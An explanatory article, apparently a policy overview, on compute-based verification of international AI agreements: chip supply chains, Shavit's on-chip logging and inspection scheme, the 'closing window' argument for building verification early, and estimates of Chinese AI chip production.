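# The closing-window argument for compute-based verification of AI

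## What is compute-based verification of AI?

Compute-based verification is a proposed way of checking whether a country or company keeps an agreement about artificial intelligence. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that AI developers need and how those chips are used. Today governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but the companies report those figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting would be even less reliable between rival states. Some researchers add that chips can be used for verification only for a limited time, while a few factories make them and a few owners hold them, so the checking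 systems have to come soon.

### Chips, operations and models

"Compute" means the processing power used to train or run AI systems. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of these at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, and researchers often state other hardware in "H100-equivalents". At full speed, an H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second in a number format common in training, or $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ a day. A single H100 would need more than three centuries to reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, so developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster that works as one machine. About 1,200 H100s would reach the threshold in a hundred days, or somewhat longer in practice, since chips spend part of their time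 waiting for data.

The cluster produces a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the model turns, say, a question into an answer. One training run takes far more compute than producing one answer, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that inference takes up most of the total AI compute because so many people use the models.

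Most verification schemes focus on training because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) uses thousands of chips for months. Once the model is trained, anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on much less hardware, and inspectors are unlikely to notice the copying.

### How an AI chip is made

Making a chip starts with design. Engineers describe the circuit, simulate it, test it for errors and turn it into a layout that a factory can manufacture. NVIDIA lists logic simulation, formal verification and regression testing among the stages of its process. Any verification feature built into the silicon has to be added during design.

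Lithography machines then use light to print the layout onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and machines that can produce and steer it are among the hardest things in the chain to build. The machines are in a fab, the factory that turns blank wafers into ones covered with finished circuits. Cutting up a wafer gives individual dies.

A processor die alone is not much use for AI because it would sit idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory solves this by storing data beside the processor and supplying it very quickly. Memory makers build it as a vertical stack, which ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes as a base die with up to 16 more dies on top. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a single base, or substrate, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains.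 Manufacturers then mount the packaged chips in servers. A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s and draws about 10 kilowatts. Operators install the servers in a data centre, which supplies the electricity, cooling and network cables.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through compute: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

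Compute is detectable in the sense that large-scale use leaves physical traces. Amazon's cloud business announced a supercomputer of 20,000 H100 chips, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that its servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts. That load needs a large building, heavy cooling and a power connection that requires approval. Satellite images can show such a site, but not what its chips are computing.

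Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Access to algorithms is harder to control. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team this way. Citation counts are about the best measure available, and they favour older researchers.

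A supply chain is concentrated when very few firms can do certain steps. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so rules on its exports affect every country that wants to build an advanced fab.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead of compute and found both worse. Too many other things use electricity, and stored code or data takes up too little space to find. But compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without needing many chips.

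Some of the four properties are also more durable than others. A chip will always be an object that somebody can count or withhold, but detectability and concentration depend on how the industry currently works. If a dangerous model needed only fifty chips, the building housing them would not stand out, and if dozens of countries had advanced fabs, watching all of them would take much more work. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

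### Three jobs, and one chip

An agreement built on compute would normally set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which it forbids or regulates a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any collection of chips big enough to break the agreement has to be under control. The verifying parties therefore have to bring new chips under control as factories make them, find the chips that already exist, and make sure that controlled chips aren't used for anything forbidden.

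Inspectors at the fab register each chip made after the agreement begins and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to what should be a monitored data centre. If a smuggler takes a chip off the truck, it becomes hidden capacity, meaning a chip whose location the verifying parties do not know. They can tell from the paperwork who held it last, and so whom to blame, but to find it they need satellite images, electricity records, sales documents or an informer. If they find the chip, they either dismantle it or move it into a monitored facility. There, inspectors, cameras, power meters and network measurements are used to track its work, and the operator can cut the power if doubts remain.

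Chips sold before the agreement never go through the factory checks, so their owners are supposed to declare them at the start. These declarations form a baseline inventory, and inspectors search for any chips the owners left out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if new chips are tracked successfully, inspectors need to do this search only when the agreement begins, because no new chips will reach hidden sites afterwards.

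Even when the location of the chips is known, their owner could describe a training run falsely or leave it out of the declaration. Baker and colleagues would counter omissions by requiring the declared work to account for all the computation the cluster could have done in the period. They also warn that a system is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will look for the check least likely to catch him.

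### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts twenty proposed hardware mechanisms by function. Monitoring means observing what chips are doing, for example with a meter on a data centre's power supply. Verification in the narrow sense means checking whether a particular claim is true, for example by sending inspectors to a site. Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach. One proposed design would give each chip a licence that expires, after which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. "Compute-based verification" in the wider sense includes monitoring and checking claims, but not enforcement. Nuclear arms control makes a similar division. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

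Verification mechanisms also differ in where they are located. An on-chip mechanism is part of the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. With secure boot, for example, the chip starts only if its system software carries an approved digital signature, so it could be made to run software that keeps records for inspectors. Chipmakers already ship versions of secure boot, though these probably wouldn't withstand attacks by a determined state. An off-chip mechanism sits outside the chip, such as a network tap that copies the traffic between chips for later comparison with what the owner declared.

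On-chip features can reveal the most, but the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and older chips may need replacing. Some off-chip devices could be added to hardware already in use, but the simpler ones reveal less. Power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot reveal the content of a computation, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

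### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and unusually complete scheme for fitting these pieces together to verify training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The scheme has parts on the chip, in the data centre and along the supply chain.

Firmware on the chip pauses the work at random moments and copies the weights out of high-bandwidth memory. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each copy holds only a slice of the model. The firmware then computes a hash of the slice, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact slice could produce, and keeps the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The owner stores the slice itself.

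A model's weights are the nearly exact result of its random starting point, its training settings, and its data in a particular order, but an inspector can't learn anything from a slice of weights alone. Shavit therefore requires the owner to keep a transcript of each run that records these inputs, along with full copies of the weights saved at intervals. To test a transcript, the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring copies, repeats the training from the earlier to the later, and checks whether the result is close to the later copy. It will not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. Re-running a few segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. The verifier would do this on a small cluster that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks, so that the owner's data and weights do not leak.

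To evade the rules, an owner could report one long forbidden run as a series of short permitted ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check.

The supply-chain part is a directory of who owns each AI chip, plus random physical inspections to catch owners who tamper with the firmware or withhold its records. Inspectors do not need to see every chip. They need to find one that took part. Suppose a developer who owns 100,000 H100s spends a year going about $10^{25}$ operations past the limit. That takes around 314 chips. With a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip has about a 95% chance of having recorded one in the past month. A single random inspection then exposes the run with probability $q \approx 0.003$. The chance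 that $n$ inspections all miss is $(1-q)^n$, so catching the run with 90% probability takes

$$n \geq \frac{\log(0.1)}{\log(1-q)}$$

or about 770 inspections a year.

The number of inspections grows with the stock of chips and shrinks as the violation gets bigger. For a violation the size of GPT-3's training run, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, the same developer would need some 24,000 inspections a year. For the whole world, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that catching runs of $10^{25}$ operations would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But Koopmanschap and Barten already cite a world stock of 20.2 million AI chips, which would about double the workload if nothing else changed.

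The transcript test is the least certain piece. Other researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of it, and Shavit's setting is harder because the cheat knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. He left a provably secure method as an open problem. Ansari's survey in April 2026 still classed this kind of proof as needing research, with no working prototype. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware can't reliably distinguish from AI work, so some chips would have to be exempt until somebody finds a way to do this.

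The scheme covers only chips that can run the logging firmware. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, but noted that the sooner manufacturers add the features, the more chips the system will cover.

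## What does the closing-window argument claim?

Shavit's remark that earlier adoption covers more chips is a mild version of a claim that other researchers have since made much more strongly. They think governments could lose the chance to build a checking system at all, because the conditions that make one practicable will not last. Put together from their papers, the argument runs like this:

1. Rival states that agree to limit AI will want proof of each other's compliance. Proof requires control points, places where an inspector can count, examine or stop something developers cannot do without.
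2. Concentration supplies the control points. A few firms make AI chips, and frontier training takes clusters so large that few owners have them.
3. Both conditions are fading. Chipmaking is spreading, and a model of any given ability needs less compute each year.
4. Designing a verification system and getting it into enough chips and data centres takes years.
5. So the work has to start now.

People look for control points partly because they lack alternatives. The UN Scientific Advisory Board brief notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly, and it lists compute among the most promising things to check instead.

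The argument relies on concentration in two ways. Few companies manufacture the chips, so governments could require a feature in nearly every new one. Inspectors also have few places to watch, because there are few large clusters. Either advantage could disappear while the other remained.

The conclusion also depends on when the window closes. If it stayed open until 2060, the premises could all be true and the work could still wait. The argument also requires someone to want an agreement before the window closes, which can't be inferred from chip production data.

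### Who has made the argument

Sastry and colleagues gave an early and cautious version of the argument in February 2024. They wrote that compute is easiest to govern when a given capability takes a lot of it, each unit is expensive, and using it requires a large data centre. Better algorithms reduce the compute a capability needs, operations are getting cheaper, and training methods that need less communication between sites reduce the need for a large data centre. Compute therefore becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

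They did not say when the window would close. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls over time, but they expected the compute needed to build the best model of the day to keep rising. An agreement covering only frontier models could therefore keep working long after a ban on GPT-4-level models had become unenforceable.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (June 2025) made the argument more urgently in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They designed a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls for halting training runs above a threshold, each applied at a chokepoint such as chip fabrication or sale. They warned that "the window for action is narrowing" and might close within a few years. Much of their urgency comes from a forecast that leading developers could cross dangerous capability thresholds in 2027 or 2028. The forecast, if right, is a good reason to hurry, but it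 has little to do with how many countries can make chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, if governments implemented it today. Delay makes it more likely that AI will speed up AI research, that hardware will be more widely distributed, and that bottlenecks in the supply chain will loosen.

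Proponents also give a separate reason not to delay a pause. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive checks.

Ansari gave the fullest statement of the argument in April 2026, calling the problem a "temporal constraint". Ansari argues that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that building them could take about as long as chip manufacturing will remain concentrated. That concentration ends in about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are illustrative and not based on a model of chipmaking.

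### Four clocks

Ansari names three trends that are narrowing the window: training across distant sites, more efficient algorithms, and the spread of chip factories. He defines the window by how concentrated chip manufacturing is, but only the spread of factories changes that. The other two trends make small or scattered clusters more useful, regardless of who made the chips. The distinction matters because there are at least four separate deadlines.

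How quickly chipmaking spreads determines how long governments can have features built into new chips and track each chip from the factory. The spread seems to be slow. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and Ansari quotes an assessment that Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away".

The compute needed for a given capability falls faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it drops threefold each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Koopmanschap and Barten call the cluster size at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For finding sites that nobody has deliberately concealed, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If training a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, a threefold annual fall would bring the requirement down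 to that point in about two years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself. Even a fixed threshold can become harder to check, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, its size relative to all AI compute also matters. As the world's stock of compute grows, a forbidden run becomes a smaller share of it and could fall within the measurement error of, say, a power sensor.

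Unmonitored chips are accumulating as factories keep shipping chips without verification features, and no international body keeps an agreed count. Shavit expected such chips to matter less over time, whereas Scher and colleagues say the danger depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. Which view is right depends on the agreement. Old chips do become less important if it restricts only frontier AI. But if it bans AI that reaches a fixed level of ability, a hidden chip that still works in 2030 will be more useful to a cheat than it was in 2026, because algorithms will have improved. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but think governments may build them once they recognise the stakes.

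Dangerous AI could arrive before any of this happens. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). They warned in their letter that automated AI research may push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and said that the tools needed for a slowdown do not yet exist (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). A verification system finished in 2034 might work perfectly and still be too late, so this clock limits when verification would be useful, not whether it is feasible. AI that automates research would probably also find more efficient algorithms, which would speed up another clock by reducing the compute needed for a forbidden model.

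### The argument as an inequality

Let $T_R$ be the time needed for research, $T_D$ the time to deploy the system widely enough, $T_N$ the time to negotiate the agreement, and $W$ the remaining life of the window. If these steps follow one another, the system arrives in time only if

$$T_R + T_D + T_N < W$$

Ansari estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and then four years to deploy, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If the window closes at the start of 2032, his pessimistic date, work had to begin between 2024 and the middle of 2026. If it closes in 2036, his optimistic date, work has to begin between 2028 and the middle of 2030. Starting now is therefore slightly too late for the first date and a little early for the second. The gap between the two dates is larger than any margin he finds, so his estimates are not enough to determine whether there is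 still time.

They also leave out negotiation. Adding two years of negotiation brings the slower schedule to ten years, so the process would have to start in 2026 to fit within the optimistic window. Ansari cites a warning that institutions for governing AI may take "years or decades" to build, which would use up the whole window whichever closing date is used.

But the steps need not follow one another. Engineers can work while diplomats talk. If deployment has to wait for both of them to finish, the condition becomes

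$$\max(T_R, T_N) + T_D < W$$

and a negotiation shorter than the research costs no extra time. Research is also the one step that a single country or company can begin alone. Somebody who thinks a treaty is remote can still accept this as a reason to start the engineering, provided the treaty is not so remote that the window closes first.

$W$ also differs between mechanisms. A meter built into the chip requires cooperative chipmakers, so its deadline depends on the spread of chipmaking. The deadline for a satellite search for undeclared sites depends on how large a useful cluster has to be. A power meter at a declared data centre is much less affected by either factor. The times on the left-hand side vary too. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that operators could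 quickly retrofit to existing data centres. If such a system proved good enough for rival states, deployment might take far less than four years, and the premise that building takes years would be much weaker. A single calculation for verification as a whole therefore can't be right. Each component has to pass the test separately, and the agreement fails if an essential one misses its deadline.

### Installing a system and operating it

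A verification system might need concentrated chipmaking to get started but not to keep working. The window for installing it could then be much shorter than the window for operating it.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hidden chips need only one search, at the start. This suggests that once the chips are in monitored facilities, a fall in the compute needed for a violation does not in itself weaken the monitoring, although it makes monitoring more expensive because more owners become capable of cheating. Sastry and colleagues observe that mechanisms built into a chip keep working throughout its life, whoever owns it.

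New factories are the obvious threat to an installed system, because a country outside the agreement could start making chips without the features, or a member could build a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier chips infeasible today. They expect it to become possible as the required chips get simpler, but a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

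Falling compute requirements also mean that a single search at the start may not be enough. Suppose inspectors miss a cluster with a ninth of the computing power needed for a forbidden run. If requirements fall threefold each year, that cluster will be big enough two years later, even if its owner adds no chips. The first search therefore has to find clusters well below the current danger level, or the parties have to keep searching or slow the fall in requirements. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would slow the fall by restricting research into more efficient algorithms, partly because continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. If that worked, it would keep the operating window open, but inspectors would have to check what thousands of researchers are working on, which is very different from counting chips.

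Installing verification early makes it somewhat more durable, though this helps more against the spread of chip factories than against better algorithms. How much it helps depends heavily on how many chips the first search misses.

### How strong is the claim?

People who say the window is closing may mean that verification will later be impossible, that it will be harder and more expensive, or only that it would be wise to have the tools ready. Different evidence would refute each claim.

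Ansari comes closest to saying "impossible". If the work starts too late, he writes, researchers may be left with proposals that "can no longer be implemented" because governments have lost the leverage to make manufacturers adopt them. That applies to mechanisms that need a mandate on chip designs. In his own survey, he rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as deployable today, and neither requires control of a fab. The wider claim would be refuted, for example, by a convincing trial in which rival states satisfied each other using equipment added to existing data centres, or by good evidence that new chipmaking countries would accept verification voluntarily. The claim could also fail because the window has already closed. This would be the case if hidden chips that nobody could find were already sufficient for a forbidden run, and starting now would not reopen it.

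The claim that delay makes verification more expensive is easier to defend, and it is roughly what Sastry and colleagues and Scher and colleagues say. More unmonitored chips mean a longer search, and smaller clusters mean more buildings to check. The claim would be wrong if the cost of reaching a given level of confidence stayed flat or fell. That could happen if sensors and analysis improve faster than the task grows, or if old chips leave service quickly. It might also happen under an agreement that restrains only the frontier, because frontier clusters keep getting bigger and easier to see. None of the papers measures this cost over time, so the claim rests on the direction of the trends and doesn't establish how much a year's delay matters.

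The insurance version of the argument is the least demanding. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government create "option value" for international cooperation, including by preparing verification measures through its AI dialogue with China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly argues for having the tools before anyone needs them. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

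The argument needs only that building the tools takes longer than the warning governments get before they want them, so it can hold even if the window never closes. If $p$ is the probability that governments will want an agreement, $B$ the benefit of having the tools ready then, and $C$ the downside of early work, the work is worth doing when $pB > C$. Evidence that governments would never sign would refute the argument by pushing $p$ towards zero, and evidence that engineers could build the tools within months of a crisis would refute it by shrinking $B$. Serious harm from the early work would raise $C$.

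The insurance argument is the hardest of the three to refute, but it justifies the least. A pilot on one rack is cheap, so even a small $p$ may justify the cost. Requiring new circuitry in every AI chip costs far more and affects every buyer, so anyone who wants to require it immediately has to show that waiting would make it impossible or much more expensive.

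## How concentrated is the production and ownership of AI chips?

A government that wanted new circuitry in every AI chip would have to persuade very few companies, because one to three firms control each of the hardest manufacturing steps. Five American companies own most of the finished chips. A rival supply chain is most likely to develop in China. China produces far less computing power than Nvidia, but perhaps already enough to undermine some agreements.

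### The suppliers

ASML is still the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. "Advanced" here means the process generations called 3 to 5 nanometres, which current frontier AI chips use. TSMC also essentially controls the capacity for CoWoS, the advanced packaging method for these chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

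Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), SK Hynix took 50% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding). SK Hynix had 58% one quarter earlier, so market share can shift quickly among the three, but inspectors would still have the same three firms to watch.

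Chip design is less concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Google and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, so competition between them doesn't add to the fabs that inspectors would need to visit.

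Packaging and HBM plants are better places to count AI chips than the fabs that make processor wafers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers became parts for phones, PCs and network equipment, so an inspector at a TSMC fab would see mostly irrelevant chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure for packaging, 80–85%, after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025.

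### The owners and the users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share has been falling. The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies, xAI and others, including unidentified owners.

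The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so another 200,000 smuggled H100s would raise China's share by only about one percentage point. A bigger problem for inspectors is that the shares are based on the owner's nationality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. The five companies' 71% is a minimum for American ownership, but it is not a measure of how much computing power an inspector would find in the United States.

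The companies training frontier models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. Together the five were using about 6.1 million, or some 38% of the 16 million that were probably running by then. Not every chip was running because chips take time to install, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains.

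OpenAI and Anthropic own very little AI hardware, so an inspector would need permission from the cloud company hosting the chips to enter the building and attach a meter. The inspector would also need the laboratory's records to find out what the chips were computing. Both laboratories have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so the use of AI chips is likely to become more concentrated over the next few years.

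### Growth and dispersal

In October 2026, Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This means it has grown $2^{12/9} \approx 2.5$ times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

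Total computing power can grow without more firms or countries making or holding it. This has happened recently, as the five big owners increased their share while sales boomed. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is growth of about 3.3 times a year, faster than that of chip sales.

Still, smaller owners' holdings more than doubled during 2025, while their share of the world's stock shrank or at best stayed level. At the end of the year, the 29% held outside the five big companies came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock had tripled from roughly 6.7 million a year earlier. Even if smaller owners had held 37% of that earlier stock, as they did in early 2024, they would have had only about 2.5 million.

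If an agreement sets a fixed threshold, the number of owners with enough chips to reach it matters. Reaching $10^{25}$ operations in a hundred days takes about 1,200 H100s, and the number of owners with that many can rise every year even while Google and Microsoft's share of all chips grows. If the agreement covers only the largest runs of the day, the share held by the largest owners is more informative, and that share has been rising, which makes inspection easier.

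### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are much faster and equal 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

A good part of this output depends on foreign components. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. It breaks down this year's production by the memory in each chip:

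| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, not counting the 950PR, the largest item in the table. Each version of the 950 does roughly half the arithmetic of an H100, so the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, where slow memory matters less, so it is probably a poor chip for training. Counting AI chips by tracking HBM would miss the 950PR, which is half the chips Huawei makes this year.

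Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for its processors. SMIC's best process in mass production, the 7-nanometre N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million.

Yield, the proportion of dies that work, also seems to be a problem. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them to lose fewer to defects. If defects land at random with density $D$, a die of area $A$ escapes them with probability

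$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

For example, a defect density that ruins 70% of the larger dies ruins only about half of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more working dies from each wafer by making them smaller, but each die has less computing power.

Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch doubts that Chinese versions will be ready by 2030. Until then, SMIC probably can't get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process. It could use its older machines to print fine patterns in more passes, but this is slower and costs more.

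China's memory production is advancing faster. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, had 10% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that goes into HBM stacks, in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Epoch uses an estimate that CXMT will start 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. On that basis, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese supply for Huawei. The gap in computing power would narrow less, from about 200-fold to 100-fold, because Nvidia's chips are also improving.

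The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei even further behind, arguing that it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. A hundredfold increase on Epoch's 2026 figure for Huawei would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but Huawei is a small producer according to both.

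The comparison also depends on the unit. Measured by memory bandwidth, which limits some AI work more than arithmetic speed does, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of about 1%. However, weak software makes Huawei's chips less useful. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from engineers Huawei sent.

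### How soon could a second supply chain arrive?

Epoch's projections up to 2028 fit with Koopmanschap and Barten's view that dispersal is unlikely in the coming years. They also fit with a summary by Belfield, who has proposed a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari quotes him as saying that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades" away. The projections for 2030 fit less well. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China expands its memory production very rapidly. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it is comparable to all the AI computing power running in the world at the end of 2025.

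A commenter in an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, makes a more aggressive forecast while defending AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The commenter gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because China might have mastered EUV by then and American developers may run short of electricity. This is an informal judgement without a production model behind it, so it deserves much less weight than Epoch's estimates. Epoch also expects Chinese EUV machines some time after 2030, so the two forecasts differ mainly about the decade that follows, which includes Ansari's illustrative closing dates of 2032 and 2036.

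Most of these forecasts are about when China will catch up or stop needing imports, but cheating on an agreement would take much less. On paper, the 500,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei could make this year with Chinese memory would fill about 400 clusters, each able to reach $10^{25}$ operations in a hundred days. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would forbid runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$. Even at $10^{27}$, the chips would fill about four clusters. Poor software and slow memory would reduce these numbers, perhaps severely. But SMIC already makes chips without EUV machines, so withholding the machines limits how good its chips can be without stopping production. An uncooperative China may already have enough of its own supply chain to violate an agreement with a low threshold.

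### Which checks would suffer most?

Mandatory features built into the chip would be weakened most. The four American designers accounted for about 97% of the computing power in Voronoi's figures, and a rule binding them and TSMC would cover nearly all of it. The other 3% came from Huawei, which could leave the features out. Even if Huawei included them, other countries would have to trust features that a Chinese company had designed and a Chinese fab had made.

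Tracking chips from the factory could still work with a second supply chain if the country that owns that chain takes part. In China, inspectors would mainly have to add SMIC's fabs, the memory plants of CXMT and the smaller XMC, and the firms that package the chips. Without China's consent, they would have to estimate production from outside, which is harder for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's. Epoch AI can work out Nvidia's sales from the company's reported revenue, but it has no such model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its ranges for Ascend chips too literally.

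At declared data centres, power meters and cameras work with any brand of chip. Network taps may need redesigning for each brand, because Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips with copper cables, while Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips across 16 racks, partly with optical fibre.

Weaker chips may make a hidden data centre easier to find by satellite, because they need more power for the same computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is around 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice what a site using H100s needs. Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 10 megawatts. At Horinger's efficiency, a site would draw that much power with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents,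 so a hidden cluster of Huawei chips could have only about half the computing capacity of a hidden H100 cluster before it became detectable.

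## Do export controls and compulsory chip features speed up rival chip industries?

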